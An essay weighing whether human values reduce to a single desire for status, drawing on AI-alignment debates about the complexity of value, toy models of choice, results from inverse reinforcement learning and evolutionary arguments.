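# Whether human values reduce to a single drive for status

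## The claim that human values reduce to status

People pursue tennis titles, money, academic citations, friendship and happiness, and they usually speak of these as different things. On the many-values account, they are right to do so, because a person wants several things for their own sake and none of these wants reduces to the others. Much of the variety is superficial on the single-drive account, because the pursuits are means to one simple value, status, which people seek wherever they can get it. In a mixed account, status is one value among several and adds to the appeal of many pursuits.

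Most of the evidence comes from psychology and economics, but this version of the dispute comes from writing on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Anyone specifying a machine's goal needs to know how long a description of human wants would have to be. If status lies behind most of them, the description might be short.

### The 2018 exchange

People interested in alignment discussed the question online in 2018, starting with an essay whose author argued that human values had once been simple. In this account, early humans wanted food, victory over rivals and sex, and because all of these were hard to get, they rarely had much doubt about what to do next. The essayist claimed that each want changed as it became easier to satisfy. When food became abundant, people developed elaborate preferences about flavour. Those who had plenty no longer needed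 to fight over resources, so they competed for standing instead. Contraception and pornography separated sex from reproduction, and people sought variety. The essayist thought morality had followed a similar course. "Protect your relatives and friends" is a clear rule in a dangerous world, but it gives way to hard dilemmas about whose welfare counts for how much once the world is safe.

The explanation is that evolution gave humans drives that served reproduction in the conditions of the time, and these drives keep optimising after the conditions change. When food is scarce, eating more is closely tied to living longer. In a full supermarket, the choice between two cheeses does not affect survival, but the shopper still chooses, and the essayist thinks the choice is mostly noise. Another participant compared the process to a radio receiver that has locked on to a station but keeps adjusting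 back and forth around the best setting. If this is right, people with growing resources will disagree about more and more things, because their remaining wants have no common source.

A commenter agreed that the wants left after material ones are satisfied are those that conflict, but argued that they are not noise and that most are desires for status, which are as basic and universal as wanting food or comfort. These desires also still serve their evolutionary function, since people who outrank their rivals can leave relatively more descendants. They are hard to satisfy for everyone because status is relative.

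The essayist objected that tastes in food and sex do not look like bids for status. The essayist also argued that, except perhaps for wealth and political power, only accident determines which contests carry prestige. The best tennis player, the best player of the video game DOTA and the most cited researcher can each put unlimited effort into staying on top, but their society could as easily have admired something else. The commenter granted that the prestige of tennis is an accident but asked why that should count towards the complexity of human *values*, since people who compete at tennis or DOTA are all seeking the same simple thing, status.

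By this stage the essayist and the commenter agreed on the facts about tennis but disagreed about what belongs in a description of a person's values. The essayist would list tennis among the things a tennis champion wants, because the champion organises her life around it. The commenter would list status, and would put tennis in a separate description of the society she grew up in and the skills it happens to reward. The commenter's description of her values is much shorter, and only it implies that in another society she would have devoted herself to a different contest. However, the commenter's reply did not address food and sex, which the status claim must either exclude or explain.

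Another participant doubted the history that the essayist and the commenter shared. An observer of early humans might have said that they were maximising their number of descendants, and an observer today might say that people want happiness, meaning and validation. But this participant argued that the instincts behind human planning have changed little between the two periods, and that hunter-gatherers like happiness and meaning too. If so, these wants existed alongside hunger rather than appearing only once it was satisfied. The participant cited no study, and the hunter-gatherers whom anthropologists have interviewed are modern people, so the remark is at most suggestive. "Validation" is also close to status. The essayist answered that the instincts may well be old, but that they do little to determine what a person will want once the obvious wants are satisfied.

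### The thesis that values are complex

The commenter's question about tennis was aimed at a fairly precise thesis. In *Complexity of value*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, considers an artificial intelligence that must act well without any further information from humans. He holds that the preferences built into it would need to contain a large amount of data, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A million repetitions of "01" have a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. A reference entry also titled *Complexity of value*, on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of alignment, states the thesis more loosely, saying that what people care about can't be summed up in a few simple rules.

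Both illustrate it with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures and people seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, virtue, friendship, fairness, achievement, freedom, security and novelty, and it ends with forms of status: "good reputation, honor, esteem, etc." According to the single-drive account, people who value many of the earlier entries are really valuing status.

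The dispute depends on the distinction between terminal values, which people want for their own sake, and instrumental values, which they want because they lead to something else. Most people value medicine instrumentally, since hardly anyone would take it if they could be healthy without it. A person can have many instrumental values and very few terminal ones. An example from LessWrong is survival, a single desire that generates innumerable plans and subgoals and so explains a great deal of human activity. It also leaves a great deal unexplained, because people want more than to stay alive. According to the single-drive account, status explains human activity in the same way, but much more of it.

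The claim therefore holds only if the champion wants tennis as a means and status for its own sake. If she wants admiration only because it brings money, friends or lovers, then status is also a means, and the one simple value, if there is one, must be something else. Tyssedal's *Concern with position and cooperation*, an analysis of how concern for relative standing affects joint effort, reports some evidence that people value status for its own sake. The commenter's point about descendants does not help here, because it concerns why evolution might have produced a desire for status, and a person can have that desire without thinking about genes.

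Yudkowsky offers a test for claims that people do A only to get B. Cases in which A leads to B are easy to find. A little more freedom, for example, often makes a person a little happier, so somebody who cared only about happiness might well choose it. The test is to look for a third option, C, that would deliver B even better than A does, and ask whether people would be satisfied with it. A powerful agent that cared only about happiness would skip freedom and produce a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness. Most people recoil from that outcome, which suggests that they never wanted freedom merely as a route to happiness. The same test applies, at least in principle, to the tennis champion. One would offer her equal or greater admiration without tennis and see whether she missed the game.

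Yudkowsky breaks the thesis into narrower propositions. The first, intrinsic complexity, is that what people value consists of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. He illustrates it with what he calls a very bad example, though perhaps a useful one for intuition. Someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to a machine, and the machine proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a perfect simulation. The person objects that relationships ought to be real, and the machine asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds a preference that the machine could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

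Fragility is the claim that losing a small part of a specification of human values can destroy most of the value. An analogy on LessWrong is that dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly does not connect the caller to someone 90 per cent similar to that friend.

The status claim most directly contradicts the proposition of incompressibility, which holds that attempts to reduce all these values to one elegant principle fail. Yudkowsky gives a counting argument for expecting such failures in advance. There are 2^8000 possible files of 1,000 bytes but only 2^7920 of 990 bytes, so only about one 1,000-byte file in 2^80 can have a description even ten bytes shorter than itself. (Yudkowsky uses the far more cautious bound of one in 1,024.) He also cites failed attempts, including Jeremy Bentham's to reduce all value to pleasure and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's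 to reduce it to the compression of sensory information. Reducing all value to status would be another attempt of this kind.

The counting argument seems to me the weakest part of the case, although its arithmetic is sound.

The counting argument concerns files drawn at random, but human wants, which natural selection shaped, were not drawn at random. The paths of the planets also looked irregular until somebody found the rule. The argument can put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a reduction, but it cannot show that a particular reduction is false.

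Whether human values reduce to status matters a good deal to people who specify goals for machines. Yudkowsky contrasts values with factual reasoning, which has a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. Because of that core, a species that evolved to find fruit trees and avoid poisonous snakes could later work out general relativity. If values have no such core, a system that behaves well on the problems its designers tried may behave badly on the next one. A successful reduction to status would supply something like a core, at least for the part of human life it covered.

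Even then, the description might not be short. Yudkowsky notes that many entries on Frankena's list probably have no simple definition that separates their valuable forms from their worthless ones, and esteem seems to be one of them. A programmer would have to specify what counts as respect, who it must come from, and whether flattery or a crowd of admiring robots would be enough. The commenter who refers to one simple value is claiming both that people want one thing and that it is simple, and the first claim could be true without the second.

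### What counts as status

*Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015), a research review published in *Psychological Bulletin*, defines status, or prestige, as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person. The review distinguishes status from power, financial success and social belonging, all of which tend to accompany it.

A person can have power, wealth or belonging without having status. A customs officer who can hold up a shipment for a week has power over the importer, who may despise him. A lottery winner can become rich without being admired any more than before, while a poor poet may be greatly admired. Someone can belong securely to a choir without being thought a good singer. The word "voluntary" also excludes dominance, meaning rank gained by fear or force, as when people step aside for an armed robber they do not admire.

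The claim that human values reduce to a drive for status is informative only to the extent that status is clearly distinguished from money, power, friendship and fear. If all of these count as status, nearly every human pursuit will seem to aim at it, but only because other motives have been relabelled as status.

In the 2018 exchange, the commenter similarly treated "positional" and "status" as equivalents. A positional good is one whose worth to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. For example, a house that seemed ample may seem cramped once larger ones are built around it. Status is usually positional, since admiring someone as the best player requires that others be worse. But people can want a positional good without wanting anyone's respect. A parent who wants a child near the top of a school's admission list may care only about getting a place, not about whether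 anyone sees the list. Evidence that people care about relative position therefore does not by itself show that they care about status. Yvette Drissen argues that changes in the meaning of "positional good" have confused economists and philosophers, particularly about whether one person's gain must equal another's loss.

### Three claims of different strength

The strongest version of the status claim is that every human motive is a desire for status. It is hard to see how this could include the wish to stop a toothache or to sleep, unless "status" means "whatever a person wants". A narrower version is that once people have met their basic needs, their remaining motives are desires for status. The weakest version, the mixed account, is that status is one strong motive among several.

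People confuse these versions of the claim. For example, someone correctly observes that colleagues resent it when a manager passes on their idea without credit, and concludes that office life is nothing but a contest for standing. The observation supports the mixed account but not the bolder claims. The 2015 review's conclusion that the desire for status is "fundamental" can be misread in the same way. In the review, "fundamental" means that the desire is widespread across cultures and ages, matters to health and well-being, and does not merely derive from the need to belong. Many other motives could be fundamental in the same sense.

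The 2018 commenter was defending the claim that the motives left over after basic needs are *mostly* about status. The commenter called desires for status as basic as wanting food or comfort, which concedes that people also want food and comfort for their own sake. The remark about one simple value sounds more sweeping, but it was an answer about tennis and DOTA. This form of the claim is much harder to dismiss, because hunger and toothache are not objections to it. The essayist's examples of food and sex are objections only in part. The desire to eat is a basic need, but a well-fed person's devotion to a particular regional cheese is a leftover motive that the claim is supposed to explain. Some of that devotion may be display, but this is less plausible for someone who eats the cheese alone and never mentions it.

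Defenders of the claim also need to fix a list of basic needs in advance. If the list is short (food, safety, comfort, sex), the claim implies that friendship, curiosity and the love of beauty are largely status-seeking, which is striking and could well be false. Each time defenders answer a stubborn counterexample by adding it to the list, the claim becomes more likely to be true but less informative. Once they have added friendship, curiosity and beauty, they are left with the mixed account.

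## What each account predicts, and when they cannot be told apart

A toy model of each account shows where their predictions differ. Suppose a person divides her week among tennis, accounting and friendship, spending t hours on each. Each hour of a pursuit earns her esteem, e, which depends on the society she lives in. It may also have a personal weight, w, which is how much she wants that hour regardless of what others think of it.

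On the single-drive account, she chooses her hours to maximise the sum of e × t across the three pursuits. On the many-values account, she maximises the sum of w × t, which leaves out esteem. On the mixed account, she maximises the sum of (w + e) × t. A fuller model would multiply e by how strongly she cares about status, since people differ in this, but the argument holds without it.

### One town, and then another

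In the player's home town, tennis earns 3 units of esteem an hour, accounting 2 and friendship 1. A single-drive player therefore plays tennis. A many-values player whose personal weights are 3, 2 and 1 does the same, and nothing either of them does in that town will reveal the difference. This holds for any fixed pattern of esteem, because one can choose personal weights equal to it, and the two models then give every possible week the same score. The many-values model can also copy a mixed player by using her totals as its weights. A biographer who recorded every hour of the player's life for forty years could fit all three models perfectly, provided that the player never left town and the esteem each activity earned there never changed.

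Now suppose that she moves to a town where people find tennis slightly ridiculous, so it earns only 0.5 in status, while accounting and friendship still earn 2 and 1. The single-drive player takes up accounting, and the many-values player carries on with tennis. Switching shows that status matters to a player, but not that she wants only status, because a mixed player can switch too. Say a mixed player has personal weights of 2 for tennis, 1.5 for accounting and 1 for friendship. If we add these to the status each activity earns, tennis beats accounting by 5 to 3.5 at home. After the move, accounting wins by 3.5 to 2.5, although she still likes tennis best.

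Staying with tennis also doesn't show that status is irrelevant. If the mixed player's weight for tennis were 4 instead of 2, tennis would still score higher in the new town, 4.5 to 3.5, so she would keep playing even though she missed the admiration.

A clearer test is to have every pursuit earn the same esteem, say 2 units an hour. The single-drive player then has no reason to prefer any of the three, but the other two players still choose tennis.

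| Account | Home town | New town | Equal esteem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-drive | 3, 2, 1: tennis | 0.5, 2, 1: accounting | 2, 2, 2: indifferent |
| Many-values (weights 3, 2, 1) | 3, 2, 1: tennis | 3, 2, 1: tennis | 3, 2, 1: tennis |
| Mixed (weights 2, 1.5, 1) | 5, 3.5, 2: tennis | 2.5, 3.5, 2: accounting | 4, 3.5, 3: tennis |

*The scores for an hour of tennis, accounting and friendship, in that order, and the resulting choice.*

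Indifference is hard to observe, because an indifferent person still has to do something and may repeat whatever she did last week. But the single-drive account implies that a very small difference in esteem should change her choice. If accounting earned her 2.1 units of esteem and tennis earned her 2, she should choose accounting.

One could also lower the esteem for tennis gradually and note when the player gives it up. The single-drive player leaves when it falls below 2, the level for accounting. The mixed player in the table stays until it falls below 1.5, and the half-unit difference measures how much more she likes tennis than accounting for its own sake. A single move from 3 to 0.5 would show only that her switching point lay somewhere between those levels.

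A person who has no preference between tennis, accounting and friendship when they bring equal esteem may still value more than status. If she also likes all three equally for their own sake, she will choose whichever brings the most esteem and be indifferent when they bring the same amount, just as a pure status-seeker would. To tell the two apart, one would have to remove the esteem altogether and see whether she still did any of the three.

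### Why one drive can produce many pursuits

In these models the player puts all her time into whichever pursuit scores highest, while real people divide their time among several. That variety does not by itself show that people have many values, because a single drive for status would also produce it if each pursuit had diminishing returns, so that the tenth hour of tennis in a week earned less admiration than the first.

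Suppose esteem grows with the square root of the hours spent, so four times the practice brings only twice the admiration. A single-drive player then does best by dividing her time in proportion to the square of each pursuit's esteem figure. If the figures are 3 for tennis, 2 for accounting and 1 for friendship, and she has 14 hours a week, she spends 9 on tennis, 4 on accounting and 1 on friendship. This earns her 14 units of esteem, against about 11.2 if she only played tennis. After the move, she still spends 40 minutes a week on tennis.

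Under the same rule, the mixed player would spend about 8.5, 4.2 and 1.4 hours at home. An ordinary diary would not show the difference between her week and the single-drive player's. Diminishing returns also change the equal-esteem prediction slightly, because a single-drive player would then divide her time evenly instead of being indifferent to the split.

### What changing the environment can reveal

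The tennis example is a small case of inverse reinforcement learning, a problem that machine learning researchers have studied since around 2000. The problem is to infer an agent's reward function, the rule that assigns a value to each situation or action, from what the agent does. Researchers usually want the reward function so that a machine can do the same task somewhere new. Several of their results bear on the status dispute because they establish how much even an observer with unlimited data could learn from behaviour.

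Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of ambiguity. No experiment can remove the first, which they call representational. Some of it is harmless, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. But an agent that gets the same reward everywhere might also do anything, so no behaviour can rule out that it is indifferent to everything. The second kind, which they call experimental, arises because the environment has never forced the agent to show which of two real preferences it has.

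A maze illustrates this. An agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also mildly rewarding, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. The agent's route in the first maze fits both explanations. After the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that y is rewarding too. In a further maze, the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which begins to show how much the two are worth relative to each other. Lowering the esteem for tennis until the player gives it up works the same way.

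An experimenter with complete control over where each action leads can learn much more about an agent's values. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the experimenter first gives the agent direct choices between pairs of situations, testing many pairs at once and keeping the winners until only the best situation remains. A similar search finds the worst. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining situation for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds to find the point where the agent switches from one to the other. The odds at that point give the situation's value. Because each round halves the remaining uncertainty, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. Valuing 100 situations to a precision of one per cent takes about 21 experiments.

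Amin and Singh concede that nobody has such control in practice. They also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged at least one square's value by more than 5.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly how much of an agent's reward remains undetermined when it is observed in a single environment. Their agent is slightly noisy, choosing better actions more often but every action sometimes, and the observer knows exactly how often it chooses each one. With n situations and k actions in each, the reward consists of n × k unknown numbers. The observed frequencies provide only n × (k − 1) independent facts, because the frequencies in each situation must add up to one. This leaves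 n numbers free, which correspond to the value of being in each situation, counting everything that will follow from it. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of these values, some reward fits the behaviour.

Observing someone in only one environment cannot show whether she values an action for itself (terminal value) or for what it leads to, such as status (instrumental value). Suppose an hour of practice raises a player's chance of winning an admired title by ten percentage points, and the admiration would be worth 10 units to her after discounting for the wait. An hour of practice is then worth one unit to her as a means to admiration. If she cared nothing for admiration but enjoyed each hour of practice by one unit, she would practise exactly as much.

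Observing an agent in two environments is usually enough to identify its reward. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, if the agent acts on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments or with two sufficiently different degrees of patience. In the example, if the player moved somewhere that titles brought no admiration, she would stop practising if she had done it for the admiration, but continue if she enjoyed it. When the environments are nearly alike, however, small errors in measuring the behaviour can become large errors in the inferred reward, so a move between two towns that admire almost the same things would reveal very little.

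The result also requires the observer to know how patient the agent is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) includes a toy problem with two expert agents. Every assumption about their patience yielded some reward that reproduced their behaviour, but about 40 per cent of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. An observer who misjudges how far ahead the tennis player plans could likewise conclude that the player loves the game when the player is actually seeking admiration over the long term.

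An observer can predict behaviour well without having found the right reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of ways to infer preferences and beliefs from human behaviour, cites a 2022 proof that learning from sufficiently varied environments can guarantee successful transfer to a new one, even when the reward is not fully identified. A status model could therefore predict what people do in an unfamiliar town and still be wrong about what they want for its own sake.

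The theorems also require the reward to stay the same while the environment changes, and whether it does depends on how the observer describes the environment. If the description lists only activities, the single-drive player's reward appears to change when she moves, since tennis was worth 3 and is now worth 0.5. If it also lists esteem, her reward stays the same and depends on esteem alone. The many-values player's reward depends on the activity alone, and the mixed player's depends on both. The theorems therefore give some support to the idea that experiments can separate the three accounts, but only if the experiments record how much esteem each pursuit brings.

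### Methods that look for several goals

An algorithm that counts a person's goals might avoid these difficulties. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes such methods dating back to 2011. They sort recorded behaviour into groups and infer a separate reward function for each group. Some use a Dirichlet process, a statistical device that lets the data influence the number of groups. Researchers have used one of these methods to divide students into types by how they behaved while learning, but it could handle only a coarse description of each student's situation, made up of 17 discrete features.

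*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) allows goals to change in the middle of an activity. A small neural network uses what has happened so far to estimate, at each step, the probability that the agent is pursuing each of several intentions. Each intention has its own reward function, and training alternates between assigning steps to intentions and improving each reward function separately. In every setting tested, the model predicted new behaviour better than the alternatives it was compared with, and the intentions it recovered were coherent enough to name. Sheng and colleagues take this to suggest that both biological and artificial agents switch between discrete goals.

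This is good evidence against describing behaviour from moment to moment with one unchanging reward, but much weaker evidence for the many-values account. Someone who practises her serve in the morning and calls a friend in the evening has two immediate intentions, and a successful algorithm should find both, but she might still be doing both for status. The single-drive account is compatible with people having many instrumental goals, and a method that groups behaviour by its immediate aim will mostly count those.

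The choice of features also limits what inverse reinforcement learning can infer. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the common approach of treating the reward as a weighted sum of features the researcher specifies. If hours of tennis are a feature and esteem is not, the algorithm may assign a large weight to tennis, but it cannot identify esteem as what the player wanted.

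### Four ways to change the situation

Psychologists and economists can't redesign a society, but they can change some of the things that the models treat as fixed, or find cases where those things changed naturally. Most of the evidence in later sections comes from four kinds of change.

One test is to hide the behaviour. If nobody will ever know what the player does, an hour of tennis earns no esteem. A single-drive player then gives up all three pursuits, a many-values player changes nothing, and a mixed player decides by her personal weights alone. Suppose the mixed player values an hour of rest at 2.5. Tennis scores 5 in public, so she plays, but it scores only 2 in private, so she rests. A player who quits in private may therefore still like tennis. A player who carries on in private is harder for the single-drive account to explain, unless she is responding to imagined approval, a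 possibility that arguments about the brain make worth taking seriously.

Yudkowsky's test can be applied to status by **offering the player another way to earn it**. The alternative should be a dull activity that earns more esteem per hour than tennis does. Giving her a lot of admiration unconditionally may change nothing, because if she never tires of esteem, another hour of tennis still adds 3 units. If the dull activity earns 4 units an hour, the single-drive player accepts, while the mixed player, for whom tennis scores 5, declines. At 6 units both accept, so the offer distinguishes the two accounts only when it is between 3 and 5 units.

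If esteem depends on rank, an improvement that lifts everybody by the same amount leaves each person's esteem unchanged. Suppose better coaching improves every player in a tennis club equally. A player who cares only about status gains nothing, but one who loves good tennis gains a great deal. The same reasoning applies to incomes and houses, which are easier to measure. Finding that people gain nothing from an equal rise would fit the single-drive account but would not establish it, because people can care about their relative position for reasons other than status.

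The accounts make different predictions about a tennis player who joins a stronger club and drops in the rankings without getting any worse. According to the single-drive account, tennis should lose its appeal and she should look for something at which she compares better. A player with many values has no such reason to switch. The test has to change her club and not her skill. If an injury spoiled her serve, she might enjoy tennis less simply because playing well is part of the pleasure, and every account predicts that she would play less.

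The single-drive account makes the strongest predictions about these changes, so one clear case of somebody who keeps making sacrifices for a pursuit with no prospect of esteem is evidence against it, at least for that person and pursuit. The mixed account is very hard to refute, because suitable values of w and e fit almost any single result. A researcher can make it more informative by estimating the weights from one test and using them to predict the result of another.

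### Whether simplicity favours status

People often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same observations, but these two accounts are about equally long when applied to one player in one town. The many-values account needs three personal weights, and the single-drive account needs three esteem figures, which describe her world rather than her values. "She wants status" is shorter than a list of everything the player enjoys, but it predicts nothing until somebody adds what earns status in her town.

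The single-drive account needs about as many numbers as the many-values account to describe many people. To describe a thousand residents separately, the many-values account needs up to 3,000 weights. If the single-drive account uses only the town's three esteem figures, it predicts that all thousand residents will live in the same way. They do not, so its defender has to add that people differ in ability and earn esteem from different things. Recording how good each resident is at each pursuit also takes 3,000 numbers.

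Figures for esteem and ability can be less objectionable than personal weights, because they can be measured without looking at how a person spends her time. Tennis clubs publish rankings, and one can ask the neighbours whom they respect. If these measurements predict what people pursue, the single-drive account explains their choices using facts that a full description of the town would include anyway. But if its defender infers that birdwatching must earn esteem because people keep watching birds, the esteem figures, like personal weights, are derived from the behaviour they are meant to explain. Much casual talk about status seems to rely on this kind of inference.

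The number of things people value independently also affects how easily a machine could learn their values. *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, a post on LessWrong, applies a known bound on the number of demonstrations that inverse reinforcement learning requires. If values vary along about a thousand independent dimensions, the bound is at least 20 billion demonstrations, and a small number of dimensions would reduce it by a factor of about 200. The post says that the direction of this effect is more reliable than the figures. It also proposes testing how many dimensions there are by asking people to make more and more pairwise comparisons until additional answers stop improving predictions. The improvement should tail off at around 150 comparisons if there are ten dimensions, and much sooner if status is the only one.

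Something can have few dimensions and still need a long description, as a commenter on the post pointed out. A language model may represent "elephant" with a single direction in its internal activity, but explaining elephants to an alien would take more than one number. The same may be true of status, since esteem is so hard to define.

### When the agent may be irrational

The results on varied environments assume that the agent pursues its goals competently, or at least errs in a known way, but humans do neither. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what an observer who sees only a person's behaviour can infer without that assumption. They divide the person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes.

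Without any restriction on the planner, we can learn nothing about a person's reward from their behaviour, because for any reward there is a planner that would turn it into exactly what the person does. The tennis player may want admiration and pursue it well, or she may want to be an obscure accountant and pursue that very badly. Watching her in more towns does not help, because the planner can include a mistake for every town.

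Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest combination of planner and reward does not solve the problem, even if it rules out the second story as too complicated. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, and they show that some of the simplest combinations are useless. In one, the person wants nothing, and her planner is a list of what she does in each situation. In another, she gets a reward for whatever she does, and her planner takes the largest immediate reward. Both reproduce her behaviour exactly, and describing either takes little more information than describing the behaviour itself.

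Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version that predicts the same behaviour. Suppose the sensible explanation is that a person wants status and plans fairly well. The reversed version is that she wants to avoid status and systematically does the opposite of what would achieve that. Its description is longer only by the instruction to reverse. If that instruction adds three bits, a simplicity rule that halves the probability for each extra bit makes the sensible version eight times as probable as the reversed one. That is a small margin for a question as basic as whether she likes or hates admiration.

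Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complicated than the useless ones, but their arguments for this are looser. A reasonable explanation has to say which choices are mistakes and how large they are. In one well-known experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more simply that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so the rest must come from something other than behaviour.

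A critic replied that this argument would prove too much. The laws of physics and the initial state of the universe also contain more information than the sequence of events they produce, because they specify what would have happened in other circumstances, yet physicists expect simplicity to help them find the laws. Likewise, a reasonable account of someone's values could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate everything she does. This criticism of the looser arguments seems right, but it leaves the question of complexity open and does not affect the proof that behaviour fits any reward when there are no restrictions on the planner.

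In the critic's example, which concerns status, a man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, in public, and to ineffective charities. Perhaps he does care, and a separate bias explains each of these facts. Or perhaps he wants his friends and himself to believe he cares, and this one motive explains all three. The second explanation is simpler, and many people would find it convincing, but much of its advantage comes from this pattern of giving. If a donor gave a great deal anonymously to charities he had investigated carefully, the status explanation would be the one that needed extra biases.

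Either side can use the planner to explain away an unwelcome result. If the tennis player keeps playing in the town that laughs at her, a defender of the single-drive account can say that she wants status but has misjudged where to find it. If she switches to accounting, a defender of the many-values account can say that she loves tennis but gave in to social pressure against her own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They add that people must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives.

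It seems modest to assume that within a year a newcomer learns what her neighbours admire and has had time to change her habits. If the tennis player is still playing ten years later with nobody watching, misjudgement of what they admire is no longer a plausible explanation.

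## Arguments from evolution and the brain

Behaviour alone is consistent with almost any account of what a person wants, so an observer needs some other basis for judging which wants people are likely to have. Evolutionary history and the structure of the brain may provide one. For example, if human brains turned out to contain separate machinery for curiosity, a desire for status alone would be an unlikely explanation of why people read about beetles.

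### How one selection pressure could produce many desires

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky argues from evolution that humans have many values. Natural selection favours genes only for leaving more copies of themselves. Biologists measure this as inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies a creature's relatives pass on as well as those it passes to its own children. A process with a single criterion might seem likely to produce creatures with a single desire, and Yudkowsky accepts that such a creature is possible in principle. It would not need to feel hunger, because it would eat once it understood that starving would stop it reproducing. It would also have no interest in sweets that reduced its fitness or in sex with contraception.

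He thinks it failed to evolve because learning from rewards came millions of years before planning. No early animal could work out that eating sugary food in autumn would build fat that lasted through the winter and let it mate in spring and have young in summer. It did not have to, as long as sugar tasted good. Genes that made sugar rewarding became more common, and each animal learned for itself where to find sugar. Rewards for building nests, scaring off competitors and helping siblings evolved in the same way. Each reward was closely connected to something the animal could do at once, and only loosely to how many descendants it would eventually have.

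Yudkowsky argues that selection for fitness alone gave humans many separate desires. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. Replacing those rewards with one desire for fitness would have required a concept nobody held before the twentieth century and detailed knowledge of what causes reproductive success. Evolution works by small modifications, so it could not redesign the whole system at once.

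Yudkowsky lists status as one of the shards, along with sex, love for one's children, singing, dancing, play and learning for its own sake. His argument is a good reason to expect something like this mixed account, but it does not establish how many shards there are. A reward for status could have produced the same behaviour as several other rewards. He includes forming strong alliances and arguing persuasively among the things that evolution made rewarding, and someone who wanted only admiration might learn to do both. A separate reward gives an animal an advantage only where its existing rewards would not already lead it to the useful behaviour.

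Eating clearly needs a reward separate from status, since a hungry person alone in a forest gets no admiration for finding berries. Curiosity probably does too. A child who turns over stones with nobody watching learns things that may be useful years later. Yudkowsky describes human curiosity as responding to particular features of problems, which don't depend on an audience. The case is weaker for singing and dancing, because people often do both in front of others and admire those who do them well.

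### Status as an abstract goal

*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* (2024), a LessWrong post by Eli Tyre, argued that natural selection did remarkably well at making people want status. Tyre conceded the usual point that contraception proves selection failed to make people want fitness. The things that earn status vary enormously, from money to technical skill, citation counts and military success. Yet people learn what counts where they live, and some spend decades climbing in professions that did not exist when the desire evolved. Tyre inferred that the brain comes prepared to learn what high status is in its surroundings and to use that as a target for planning.

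Tyre later sharpened the argument by comparing the desire for status to male sexual preferences. Heterosexual men are attracted to certain visible features, such as long legs and unwrinkled skin, which once indicated health and fertility. A man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile does not find her less attractive, so his desire is attached to the features rather than to fertility itself. Tyre could not list similar features for status. People want prestige even on internet forums where they never see one another's faces, so the desire does not seem to be attached to any particular look or gesture.

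This supports one premise of the single-drive account, that one desire can take countless local forms, including forms unknown to the people in whom it evolved, but it does not show that other desires are absent. Tyre called status "one of the major drivers" of human behaviour and attributed the goal to many humans, not all. He guessed that it evolved because a status-seeker who also had a sex drive would leave more descendants than someone trying to maximise fitness directly, so his own explanation includes two desires.

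A commenter replied that Tyre had conflated four claims. The first two are that people can want something because of what they believe about the world, and that they can plan for it over many years. The third is that all their actions in some part of life serve one purpose. The fourth is that an outsider could specify this purpose without first looking at what people want, as a biologist can specify fitness. Long careers are good evidence for the first two claims but poor evidence for the single purpose that *Godshatter* denies. The commenter thought that most people have a collection of motives that are all somewhat related to status, and that nobody had defined status well enough to check whether these motives are aimed at it.

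Whether people have a single desire for status or a collection of separate motives should be observable in their behaviour. Suppose a surgeon wants her colleagues' respect, hates it when her neighbours snub her, and enjoys being seen with a famous friend. If these all serve one desire for status, she should trade them against one another. She would skip the friend's party whenever an evening's work would earn her more respect, and a promotion would make up for the snub. If they are separate motives, the snub might hurt just as much after the promotion.

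Steven Byrnes, who studies human social drives because he thinks they may be useful in designing AI, argued that people can seek status without having any concept of it. A person might want to sit at the popular table at lunch and dream over dinner of becoming a film star. He could plan for each without connecting them. Some older part of his brain may mark both imagined futures as desirable. Tyre answered that an implicit concept of status seemed a better explanation, because people seek prestige from so many starting points and by such different routes.

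Byrnes's version could still allow for a single drive. If the same innate reward made Bob want both the table and the film career, the two ambitions would have one source, even though Bob did not have it in mind as a goal. The 2018 commenter's claim could then be true of the brain's rewards but false of Bob's own reasons, which matters when one asks what his values are.

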